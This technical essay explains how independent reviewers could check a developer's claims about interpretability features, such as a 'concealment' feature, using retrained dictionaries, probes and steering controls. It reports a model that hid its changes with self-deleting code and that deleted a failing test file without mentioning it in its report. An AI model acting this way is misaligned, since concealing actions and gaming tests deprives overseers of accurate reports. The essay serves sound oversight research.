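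Training a smaller dictionary saves money but loses detail. As dictionaries get wider, a feature for a general concept tends to split into features for special cases, which researchers call feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that becomes separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. In a narrow dictionary, specific concepts stay merged. For *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of two widths on Llama 3.1 8B. The one with 128K features had a feature for Brexit, while the closest feature in the 32K dictionaries covered historical movements in general. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods, the Mythos Preview dictionary had features for "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion"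 and "security bypass". A small dictionary might cover all of these with one feature.

Merging can make a real feature fail the test for a match. Suppose m specific directions, each pair with a cosine similarity of s, merge into one feature that points along their average. The merged feature's similarity to each of them is

√((1 + (m − 1)s) ÷ m)

With s = 0.3, this is 0.73 for three directions and 0.66 for five. A reviewer using a threshold of 0.7 would report a match if three directions had merged and a miss if five had, even though both dictionaries contain the concept.

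A miss from a narrow dictionary is therefore weak evidence. A match is stronger evidence because it shows that the concept, or a broader one that includes it, is prominent enough to appear in a small dictionary trained without the developer's settings. But a broader feature can mislead reviewers. If it covers secrecy in general, it might be active during the cover-up episode only because the agent was dealing with file permissions.

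Wide dictionaries have a different fault, called feature absorption, in which a general feature stops being active on cases that a specialised one covers. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature was inactive on "Lily" because that name had its own feature. A general concealment feature could likewise be inactive on self-deleting code, and a reviewer who monitored only that feature would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't represented concealment.

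Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, tries to keep broad and specific features in one dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues arranged 65,536 features in five nested sets and made each set reconstruct the activation on its own:

loss = Σ ‖x − (c + f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ)‖²

The sum runs over m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, and training adds the usual term for dead features. If the first 2,048 features include one for female words but not the one for "Lily", the smallest set has to reconstruct "Lily" without the specialised feature. This pushes the general feature for female words to stay active on the name.

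On Gemma 2 2B, with 500 million tokens of text and 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. It explained slightly less variance, 70 percent against 72, and took about 50 percent longer to train. The extra time would add only about $17 to the small run and $750 to the medium one, so a reviewer who can choose the training method should probably use Matryoshka.

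The evidence for Matryoshka training is limited because the absorption test measures whether features track the first letter of a word. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) points out that this is not a useful test of absorption in a specialised field. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that the method reduces these problems but does not fully solve them.

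### Text chosen for the claim

The reviewer can make a rare concept common in the training text instead of making the dictionary wide enough to hold it. For the cover-up claim, the reviewer would have the model write coding sessions, some with concealment and some without, and train the dictionary only on those. The $340 in the table includes about $70 for writing the sessions at benchmark speed.

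The clearest published test used medical text. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries on activations from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These dictionaries explained 15 to 20 percent more variance than Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries. They had features for specific concepts such as infectious mononucleosis, while the features the researchers list from a Gemma Scope dictionary include ones for "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". Some improvement is unsurprising when a dictionary specialises in the kind of text it is tested on. The text was also quite uniform, since about 94 percent of the examples came from a single collection of medical entrance exam questions.

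O'Neill and colleagues cite another case, more relevant to safety, in which a dictionary trained on general text lacked a feature for refusing harmful requests but one trained on chats had it. The model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, was tiny, and each dictionary had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. The general dictionary needed more than 32 features to reconstruct the model's refusal direction better than a single feature from the chat dictionary did. Chance may explain some of the difference, because there was only one dictionary for each kind of text.

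A reviewer with only a few relevant passages can search a larger collection for similar ones. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with 9,200 tokens of physics text, expanded them to 13.9 million by searching a general web collection, and fine-tuned a general dictionary for Gemma 2B on the result. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keywords, and the resulting features covered more of the rare physics words than those from a dictionary fine-tuned on the whole web collection.

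Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss to give rare concepts more influence. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over a batch. They replaced the average with

(1/t) × ln(average of e^(tL))

where L is the loss on one example and t controls how much the worst examples count. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the ordinary average is 2, but with t = 2 the formula gives 2.66. Training then works harder on the example it reconstructs badly. Muhamed and colleagues recommend this for detecting rare concepts, at some cost in how precisely the features can control the model's behaviour.

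Provided the sessions really contain concealment, a miss is more informative here than with general text, because the dictionary had plenty of examples to learn from. A match shows that the model has a direction for the concept, but it is somewhat less informative than a match from general text, because the reviewer went looking for that direction and learns little about how prominent it is in ordinary use.

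The main danger is that the dictionary learns the quirks of the text collection instead of the concept. When Muhamed and colleagues trained repeatedly on their original physics passages, performance improved on similar text but fell on physics questions in another format. If all the concealing sessions came from one prompt template, a feature for the template could look just like a feature for concealment. A high label score doesn't rule this out. One medical feature in O'Neill and colleagues' results scored 0.97 but was active on both a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus, so it may track the word "prolapsed" more than any medical condition. The reviewer should write the sessions from many templates and keep some templates out of training for testing.

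### Fine-tuning an existing dictionary

Fine-tuning starts from a finished dictionary instead of random values. Google DeepMind used it to build the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for the chat versions of Gemma 3. The team took user prompts from two public collections, had the corresponding Gemma model answer them, and continued training the base model's dictionaries on the resulting activations. This was faster than training from scratch, and it made the base and chat dictionaries directly comparable.

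The team relied on earlier results, including an experiment on Mistral 7B. A dictionary trained on the base model explained 61 percent of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69 percent for one trained on the chat model from scratch. Those figures exclude tokens with extreme activations, which made up less than 1 percent of the total. When those tokens were included, the base dictionary explained only 32 percent, but fine-tuning it on 5 million tokens raised this to 65 percent. Training the chat dictionary from scratch had taken 800 million tokens.

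Llama Scope found that dictionaries trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B also worked on the chat version, without fine-tuning, at every layer except the last. But base dictionaries failed to transfer to the chat version of the first Gemma 2B, where chat training had changed the weights unusually much.

For $100, a reviewer could therefore adapt the developer's dictionary to new text or to another snapshot, but the result would be far from independent of the original. When Google DeepMind built dictionaries spanning several layers from finished single-layer ones, the features ended training still fairly similar to their starting directions. The team concluded that the starting directions were good approximations. Another explanation, less welcome to a reviewer, is that training tends to leave features near wherever they began. The PaliGemma 2 dictionaries, whose features nearly all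 matched at the same position, suggest the same thing.

Finding the same feature after fine-tuning is therefore almost no evidence that an independent run would find it. But if the developer's concealment feature dies or turns into something else, even though the new text contains many examples of concealment, it probably depended on the developer's original text or settings. Without those examples, fine-tuning may simply have erased the feature. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning a general dictionary for Qwen 2.5 7B on United Nations debates reduced the variance the dictionary explained on general text from 71.9 to 51.5 percent.

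The reviewer can recover some independence by resetting the disputed feature to a random direction before fine-tuning, while keeping the rest of the dictionary. If fine-tuning produces a matching feature again, that is better evidence than a feature that was never reset and stayed the same. It is still weaker evidence than a match in a dictionary trained from scratch, because the features that were kept leave roughly the original feature's contribution to be learned.

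Koriagin and colleagues offer a better use for the developer's dictionary. They freeze it and train a small add-on to predict its errors. If r is the frozen dictionary's reconstruction of an activation x, the add-on learns to reproduce

e = x − r

and the combined reconstruction is r plus the add-on's output. With 1,024 extra features and a billion tokens of debates, explained variance on the debates rose from 69.3 to 77.4 percent and stayed at 71.9 percent on general text. The new features were also less similar to existing ones than those from the alternative methods.

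An add-on dictionary is well suited to checking the claim that no concerning features were active when the model wrote its overly broad database search. It learns from whatever the developer's dictionary failed to reconstruct, so a suspicious new feature would reveal something that dictionary missed. Training an add-on on half a billion tokens of agent transcripts would cost about $350, if the developer's dictionary has a million features and the developer shares it. Finding nothing suspicious would give limited reassurance, because 1,024 features may be too few to include one for a rare form of misconduct.

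A dictionary from an earlier checkpoint may also lack the relevant features because the model had not yet developed them. In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend studied a model that Anthropic built to behave deceptively and found that features associated with deflecting questions appeared only after a late stage of adversarial training. This is one independent researcher's analysis of one unusual model. Fine-tuning an earlier dictionary can help researchers study such changes. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, describes preliminary work at Anthropic that uses this method to see which features a training stage altered.

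Low reconstruction error does not show that an old dictionary's individual features still work. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested Google's dictionary for Gemma 3 1B after setting the smallest half of the model's weights to zero. The dictionary still explained over 92 percent of the variance, but the average number of active features fell from 11.4 to 4.5. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) treats any change in a fixed dictionary's output after fine-tuning as a real change in the model's representations. That seems too strong, because some of the changes could come from the dictionary fitting the new model less well.

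A reviewer could save money without inheriting the developer's features by starting from its own dictionary for a smaller model. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* does this with an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that converts one model's activations into the other's. Training on the larger model can then cost 50 percent less, which would save about $750 on a medium run. The smaller model would need to be similar enough to the one under review, and if that model is closed, the developer may be the only one with a suitable smaller model.

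### Several small dictionaries

Nine small dictionaries cost $540 in total, because they share one set of activations and each costs only $33 to train. A reviewer could train 81 small dictionaries for the price of one medium run. One large run with dense training costs as much as harvesting activations once for the medium run and training about 227 medium dictionaries on them.

Running more seeds measures how reliably a feature appears. If all nine small dictionaries contain a match, the reviewer can say with 95 percent confidence that the feature recurs in at least 72 percent of such runs. A single wide dictionary can't provide that figure, however much it costs. A feature that appears in only four of the nine runs is worth investigating but too unreliable to support a safety argument alone.

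Extra seeds are a poor way to find rare features. Each small dictionary can usually hold only concepts that occur at least once in about 130,000 tokens. If a rarer feature had a 5 percent chance of appearing in each run, there would be a 98 percent chance of finding it at least once in 81 runs. If its chance per run were 0.1 percent, that would fall to 8 percent, and the reviewer can't know beforehand which per-run chance is closer to the truth.

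Several small dictionaries are therefore better value than one wide one for a broad concept such as concealment, but a wide dictionary is better for claims that no concerning features were active. Agreement among the small dictionaries can make a miss look more convincing than it is, because all nine share the same text, layer and width. Splitting the nine runs across three text mixtures, with three seeds each, would expose some of these shared gaps but make the recurrence rate for each mixture less precise.

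Reviewers can practise comparing dictionaries for free, because Google DeepMind released versions of some Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries trained with different random seeds. These versions cover all five sizes of Gemma 3.

### The same recipe on an open-weight model

A reviewer without access to the closed model can repeat the developer's recipe on an open-weight model of similar size. This tests the method but not the claim about Mythos Preview.

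The open model's big advantage is that the reviewer can create cases with a known answer. The reviewer could instruct the model to hide a change from its user in one group of sessions, and to tidy up the same files openly in another. The reviewer would then train a dictionary, pick the feature whose label best fits concealment, and count how often it is active in each group. Hoffend reports a similar comparison on Anthropic's deceptive model, where 43 features reliably separated responses that concealed something from responses that confessed.

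Suppose the concealment feature is active in 90 of 100 sessions with hidden changes and in 40 of 100 innocent ones. Seeing it active would then multiply the odds of concealment versus tidying by only 2.25. If it were active in just 2 of the innocent sessions, the odds would be multiplied by 45. Developers who cite a feature as evidence should report these rates for their own model, and results from an open model would give reviewers a reason to ask for them.

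Success on the open model shows that the method can work at this scale. Failure is a reason to doubt the developer's method, but the developer can reply that its model is different or that the reviewer got the recipe wrong. With Mythos Preview, the charge of a wrong recipe would be hard to answer, because the reviewer would have to guess most of the recipe and could test one that Anthropic never used.

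Instructed concealment may also differ from uninstructed concealment. A feature could respond to the instruction to hide something and be inactive when there is no such instruction. Tasks that give the model an incentive to hide a mistake, without telling it to, would be a more realistic test but would produce fewer clear examples.

In the model-stitching experiments, small and large models learned highly similar representation spaces, which is some reason to expect lessons to carry over between models, at least for general features. But the experiments provide little evidence about whether two companies' post-training leads to the same representation of concealment.

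A reviewer willing to use a much smaller model can download dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2 or the collection by He and colleagues, and pay only to run the test sessions.

### How to spend $5,000 on the cover-up claim

Suppose a reviewer has $5,000 for GPU time, working code for harvesting activations, and access to the activations of the model snapshot that produced the disputed transcript. The developer has also shared the direction of its concealment feature. The best use of the money is to train the dictionary on text relevant to the claim and spend what remains on repeating the training with different random seeds.

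Alternatively, two medium dictionaries trained on general text would cost about $4,400. They would have plenty of features, but at the rate assumed earlier for web text, the training text would contain only about three examples of agents hiding their own actions. Both dictionaries would probably fail to learn a feature specific to this behaviour, whether or not the developer's claim was true.

A better plan is to harvest 1 billion tokens, half from ordinary text and half from agent sessions, and to train dictionaries of 262,144 features. At the illustrative rate of one example per 100,000 tokens of agent transcripts, concealment by an agent would come up once in 200,000 tokens overall, just often enough for a dictionary of this width to have a feature for it. The ordinary text gives the dictionary a chance to learn secrecy in other settings, so that reviewers can tell a feature for agents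 hiding their actions from one for secrecy in general.

| Step | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 12,500 agent sessions, at four times the benchmark cost | 92 | $280 |
| Harvesting 1 billion tokens | 160 | $480 |
| Trial runs equal to three full runs | 190 | $570 |
| Nine Matryoshka dictionaries with different seeds | 570 | $1,710 |
| Total | 1,012 | $3,040 |

If the reviewer has to write and harvest on H200s at $6.88 an hour, the total rises to about $4,000. The rest of the budget covers failed runs.

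The reviewer then checks how many of the nine dictionaries contain a match, and whether the matching features are active when the model writes the line that triggers the exploit. The same features should be mostly inactive in new sessions where the model tidies files for ordinary reasons. A feature that appears in eight dictionaries and passes both tests would strongly support Anthropic's interpretation. If it is just as active during ordinary tidying, the explanation in the model's code comment remains plausible. If no dictionary contains a match, even though all nine reconstruct the disputed tokens well, Anthropic would need to explain why its feature is so hard to find.

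The other replications provide less evidence per dollar on this claim. Fine-tuning the developer's dictionary costs much less, but the result is almost certain to match the original, so a match is weak evidence. Small dictionaries trained on general text can show that the model represents secrecy, which hardly anyone would dispute. Replicating the work on an open-weight model could show that concealment features are unreliable in general, but not what this model represented. That option is best only for a reviewer who has no access to the snapshot.

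The plan would cost about $8,300 on the larger closed model imagined earlier, which has activations twice as long as Kimi K2's and runs at a fifth of the speed, so it would not fit the budget. If the developer wrote the sessions to the reviewer's specification and recorded the activations, the reviewer's share would fall to about $4,600, but the reviewer would then have to verify a recording it did not make.

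## Cheaper checks that train no dictionary

A reviewer can test much of the cover-up claim without training a new dictionary. Most of these checks need a few hundred transcripts and less than $100 of GPU time, assuming a model like Kimi K2 and $3 per GPU-hour. They use either the developer's own feature or examples that people have labelled for the concept.

The sparsity rule determines how much of the dictionary the developer has to share. With JumpReLU or the L1 penalty, the reviewer can calculate a feature's strength from that feature's encoder weights, bias and threshold. With TopK, the reviewer needs the whole encoder, because a feature is active only if its sum is among the k largest.

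### How often the feature is right

The simplest check is to measure how often the feature is active in new sessions where the model conceals something (the hit rate) and in sessions where it does similar work openly (the false-alarm rate).

The arithmetic is the same as for repeated misses. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below q, the reviewer needs n innocent sessions without a false alarm, where

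n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − q)

A few false alarms don't ruin the test, but they make it longer.

| False-alarm rate to rule out | Sessions needed with no false alarms | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

For the hit rate, an ordinary margin of error is enough. If the feature is active in about 90 percent of concealing sessions, measuring that rate to within 5 points takes

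1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 139 sessions

Adding 299 innocent sessions brings the total to 438. At 40,000 tokens per session, writing them and running them through the model takes about 6 GPU-hours, or $18. Having a person confirm what happened in each session costs far more. At 15 minutes per session, that takes about 110 hours, or roughly $14,000 at the staff rate assumed earlier.

These numbers hold only if the sessions are independent. Suppose the 299 innocent sessions come from ten templates, with a correlation of 0.1 between sessions that share a template. They then carry about as much information as 77 independent sessions and can only rule out false-alarm rates above about 4 percent.

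The reviewer also has to decide beforehand what counts as active. A feature that is active on one ordinary token in 10,000 will be active at least once in 98 percent of sessions this long. It makes more sense to count only the tokens where the model takes the relevant action, and to require the feature to be about as strong there as it was in the disputed transcript.

A feature with a good label can still have a low hit rate. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a language model to write ten new passages resembling the text that activated each feature. In a Gemma Scope dictionary of a million features, 1,347 of those tested had labels that scored at least 0.9 out of 1. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor passages don't seem to be the cause, since people who compared 62 of the failures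 with the original examples rated 79 percent indistinguishable, against 83 percent for genuine examples. Hit rates were lower on average in wider dictionaries. The test left out features too rare to supply 15 examples in 2 million tokens, so it is a poor guide to the hit rate of a feature for concealment by an agent.

False alarms often come from particular words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that were much more active on reasoning than on other text. They then took text without reasoning and inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature. These insertions activated between 45 and 90 percent of the features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For the remaining features, a language model wrote non-reasoning passages that activated them and paraphrases of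 real reasoning that did not, so no feature passed every test.

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In a simplified model, the L1 penalty keeps a cue that is the same in every passage, such as the word "wait", but suppresses the part of the activation that varies with how the reasoning is expressed.

The cover-up transcript contains an obvious cue of this kind, the word "sneaky". A reviewer could replace it with a neutral word and check whether the concealment feature is still active when the model writes the trigger line. The reviewer could also insert "sneaky" into sessions without concealment, and write sessions with concealment that avoid all such words.

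Changing the language is another useful test. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French translations. AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Training a probe on the same sessions

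The labelled sessions can also be used to train a linear probe, which gives each activation x the score

w·x + b

Training adjusts the weights w and the number b until activations from concealing sessions score higher than those from innocent ones. This takes seconds with a few hundred examples. The reviewer can then compare the accuracy of the probe and the feature on templates left out of training.

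| | Feature is accurate | Feature is inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe is accurate | Supports the developer's label | The activations contain the information, but the feature tracks it badly |
| Probe is inaccurate | The probe probably had too few examples, or poor ones | The sessions may be unsuitable, or the layer may not represent the concept along one direction |

Comparing directions is complicated because a feature has both encoder weights and a decoder direction. The probe's w is a detector, so it is fairer to compare it with the encoder weights. The reviewer can compare the decoder direction with the average activation in concealing sessions minus the average in innocent ones.

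Even a low similarity can be meaningful. Two random directions in a space of 7,168 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.012, so 0.2 would be far above chance. But at 0.2, one direction accounts for only 4 percent of the other's squared length. As with matches between dictionaries, the reviewer should also check features for neighbouring concepts. Checking whether the probe and the feature flag the same sessions is at least as useful.

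Genuine concealment may be so rare that the reviewer has only a handful of cases. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers. With one to ten positive examples, using all the available negative examples instead of an equal number raised the best probes' AUC by about 0.05 on average. Adding one positive example written by a language model for each real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Adding ten or twenty for each real one made the probes worse, probably because they learned the language model's writing style. Spam is a much simpler concept than concealment, but the honesty test, which used a 70-billion-parameter model, is closer to what a reviewer needs.

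### Whether dictionaries beat probes

Probes usually detect a known concept better than dictionary features do. Kantamneni and colleagues compared them on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline came from a front page, using Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope dictionaries. For each task they picked the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two answers and trained a classifier on them. They then tested whether adding this classifier to five standard methods would help, choosing the method that did best on validation data for each task and scoring it on separate test data. The dictionary classifier did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding it slightly lowered average test performance.

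On average, dictionaries did not help when examples were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong. They also did worse than a simple probe on eight tasks where the test text differed from the training text. One might expect dictionaries to help more when data is poor, since their features should correspond to real concepts.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 on a task more relevant to safety, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 others that included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. Single dictionary features did much worse, and combinations of about 20 fitted the training data but did less well on the unfamiliar requests. Fine-tuning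 the dictionary on chats closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

Part of the problem was that the dictionary had lost relevant information. A probe trained on the dictionary's reconstructions scored about 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar requests than one trained on the original activations. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research in which probes detected deceptive behaviour better than dictionary features did. Partly because of these results, the Google team made basic research on dictionaries a lower priority.

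Earlier work at Anthropic found a small advantage for dictionaries on one dataset when it took each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, and dictionaries outperformed the ordinary probe on 19.6 percent of them. That share fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probe could also combine information from the whole text.

Results from 2026 mostly confirm the pattern. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations whose correct features are known. Probes detected these features with an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best dictionary reached about 0.88. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a newer design that clearly beat older dictionaries on one benchmark but improved only marginally on the 113 tasks. However, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026),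 a critical survey, argues that the positive and negative results need not conflict, because the studies chose different features, classifiers and baselines.

The best argument for dictionaries is that a probe can only detect what someone has labelled. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) draws this distinction in a physics model. A probe predicted how accurately the model reconstructed a particle's direction, with an AUC of 0.925, although no single dictionary feature passed the tests for that task. But the dictionary learned its features without labels, so it could suggest concepts that nobody had specified.

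While studying harmful intent, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless requests in their data contained questions. They corrected the data, and doubt they would have spotted the flaw using probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws using features, but were later able to find the same flaws with ordinary probes by looking at the text on which the probes scored highest.

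That weakens the defence but doesn't defeat it, because even in those cases the researchers started with a labelled dataset and looked for problems in it. A reviewer checking a claim that no concerning features were active may not know which concepts to label. A probe is the better detector for the cover-up claim, where the concept already has a name.

### Changing the feature and watching the behaviour

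The cover-up claim is about what the model represented, so it could be true even if the feature had no effect on the model's actions. If the developer also claims that the feature caused the behaviour, the reviewer has to change it. To strengthen a feature, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, used

x′ = x + αmd

where d is the feature's direction with length 1, m is a typical high strength for the feature, and α sets the size of the push. To remove the feature, the reviewer can subtract its current contribution, its strength times d. In the cover-up case, the reviewer would restart the session just before the model wrote the exploit and see whether removing the concealment feature made self-deleting code less common.

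Almost any large change to a model's activations can disrupt it, so the test needs controls. Anthropic used them when it suppressed three directions linked to Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested. It built each direction by subtracting average activations on one set of prompts from those on another. The controls came from pairs of ordinary sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. Suppressing the test-awareness directions increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, while suppressing the controls had smaller or insignificant effects.

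Controls like these are probably fairer than directions drawn completely at random, which may have little effect because the model's activations hardly vary along them. A reviewer could use both, along with unrelated features from the same dictionary, all pushed by the same amount. With 19 controls, a feature no different from them would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest effect. Testing 20 directions at three strengths on 50 sessions each takes about 22 GPU-hours, or $66. The reviewer should choose the strength on half the sessions and measure the effect on the rest, since picking the strength with the largest effect afterwards would exaggerate the result.

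If changing a feature has no effect, its label may still be right. Wang and colleagues trained 90 dictionaries on three small models and compared how easy their features were to understand, as scored by a language model, with how well the features steered behaviour. The rank correlation was only 0.30. In a random pair of dictionaries, the one with clearer features also steered better about 65 percent of the time. When they kept only the features with the largest effect on the model's predictions, the correlation disappeared. A wide dictionary may also split concealment across several features, so that removing one leaves others that produce the same behaviour.

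A successful push is also limited evidence. Korznikov and colleagues trained partly random dictionaries that scored 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. A push that changes behaviour shows that the direction has an effect on the model, but not necessarily that the dictionary has identified the concept the model uses.

### Repeating the analysis on random weights

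Another control replaces the model's weights with random numbers, so that nothing it learned remains. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained dictionaries on the original and randomised models, had a language model label 100 features from each, and tested whether the labels predicted which words activated the features. The scores were similar in many settings, though the gap was wider in the smallest models than in the largest.

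The scores did not reflect one difference between the trained and randomised models. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the randomised models they stayed tied to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero for a feature that responds only to "sneaky" and 4 bits for one that responds equally to 16 different words. A reviewer can calculate the entropy of the developer's concealment feature without a random model. High entropy alone is weak evidence that the feature represents an abstract concept, since a feature that responds to random words would also have it.

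The full control does train a dictionary, but only on 100 million tokens. With 131,072 features on a model like Kimi K2, that would cost about $55. A cheaper version retrains only the probe, using activations from the randomised model. If the new probe separates concealing from innocent sessions almost as well as the original, the two groups probably differ in their wording, and the reviewer needs better sessions. For a closed model, only the developer can supply the randomised version, unless it shares the architecture with the reviewer.

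### Gaps that only retraining can fill

All of these checks start from a feature or concept that someone has already chosen, so none can show that the developer's dictionary contains every relevant feature. For example, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. The model's fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention the deletion in its report. Descriptions from the tool that puts activations into words mentioned grading on about 10 percent of the tokens, although the model never mentioned being graded. The dictionary's feature for knowingly breaking rules was active, but Anthropic found none for awareness of a grader. It suspects that the dictionary may have been too small to learn one.

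Testing every feature Anthropic reported would not have revealed that gap. A probe could have revealed it, but only after someone thought of grader awareness. The problem is probably worst for rare concepts. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of four designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. All four still explained about 71 percent of the variance.

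The checks also cannot show how many features the developer looked at before choosing the one it reported. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of the system card, lists feature numbers as high as 2,527,250. If Anthropic numbers features in order, the dictionary has more than 2.5 million. If 200 of those had labels that would sound suspicious in a coding session, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of being active in an innocent session, at least one would be active in 87 percent of innocent sessions.

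New transcripts can show whether the chosen feature deserves its label, but not how widely the developer searched. If the developer describes its search in full, the reviewer can repeat it on innocent sessions and count how often it finds something suspicious. This takes no more sessions than testing one feature. However, the developer might leave out features it considered and dropped, or whole dictionaries that gave less convenient results. Retraining helps with omitted dictionaries, because a feature that appeared in only one of the developer's runs will probably not recur.

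It makes sense to run the cheap checks first, because if a feature's label fails them, finding the same feature in a new dictionary would not make the label correct. If the label passes, the $3,040 plan to train nine dictionaries is worthwhile when the safety argument depends on that feature and the developer has not reported how often it recurs across dictionaries.

Retraining to check a claim that no concerning features were active can be worth far more than the $48,000 to $208,000 that a medium run costs with staff. For example, if retraining has a 2 percent chance of correctly reversing a bad decision, it pays for itself when that decision would cost more than $2.4 million to $10.4 million. A bad decision about a widely used frontier model could easily cost that much. But the real chance is close to zero if the new dictionary is too narrow, or its training text too general, to learn what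 the first one missed.
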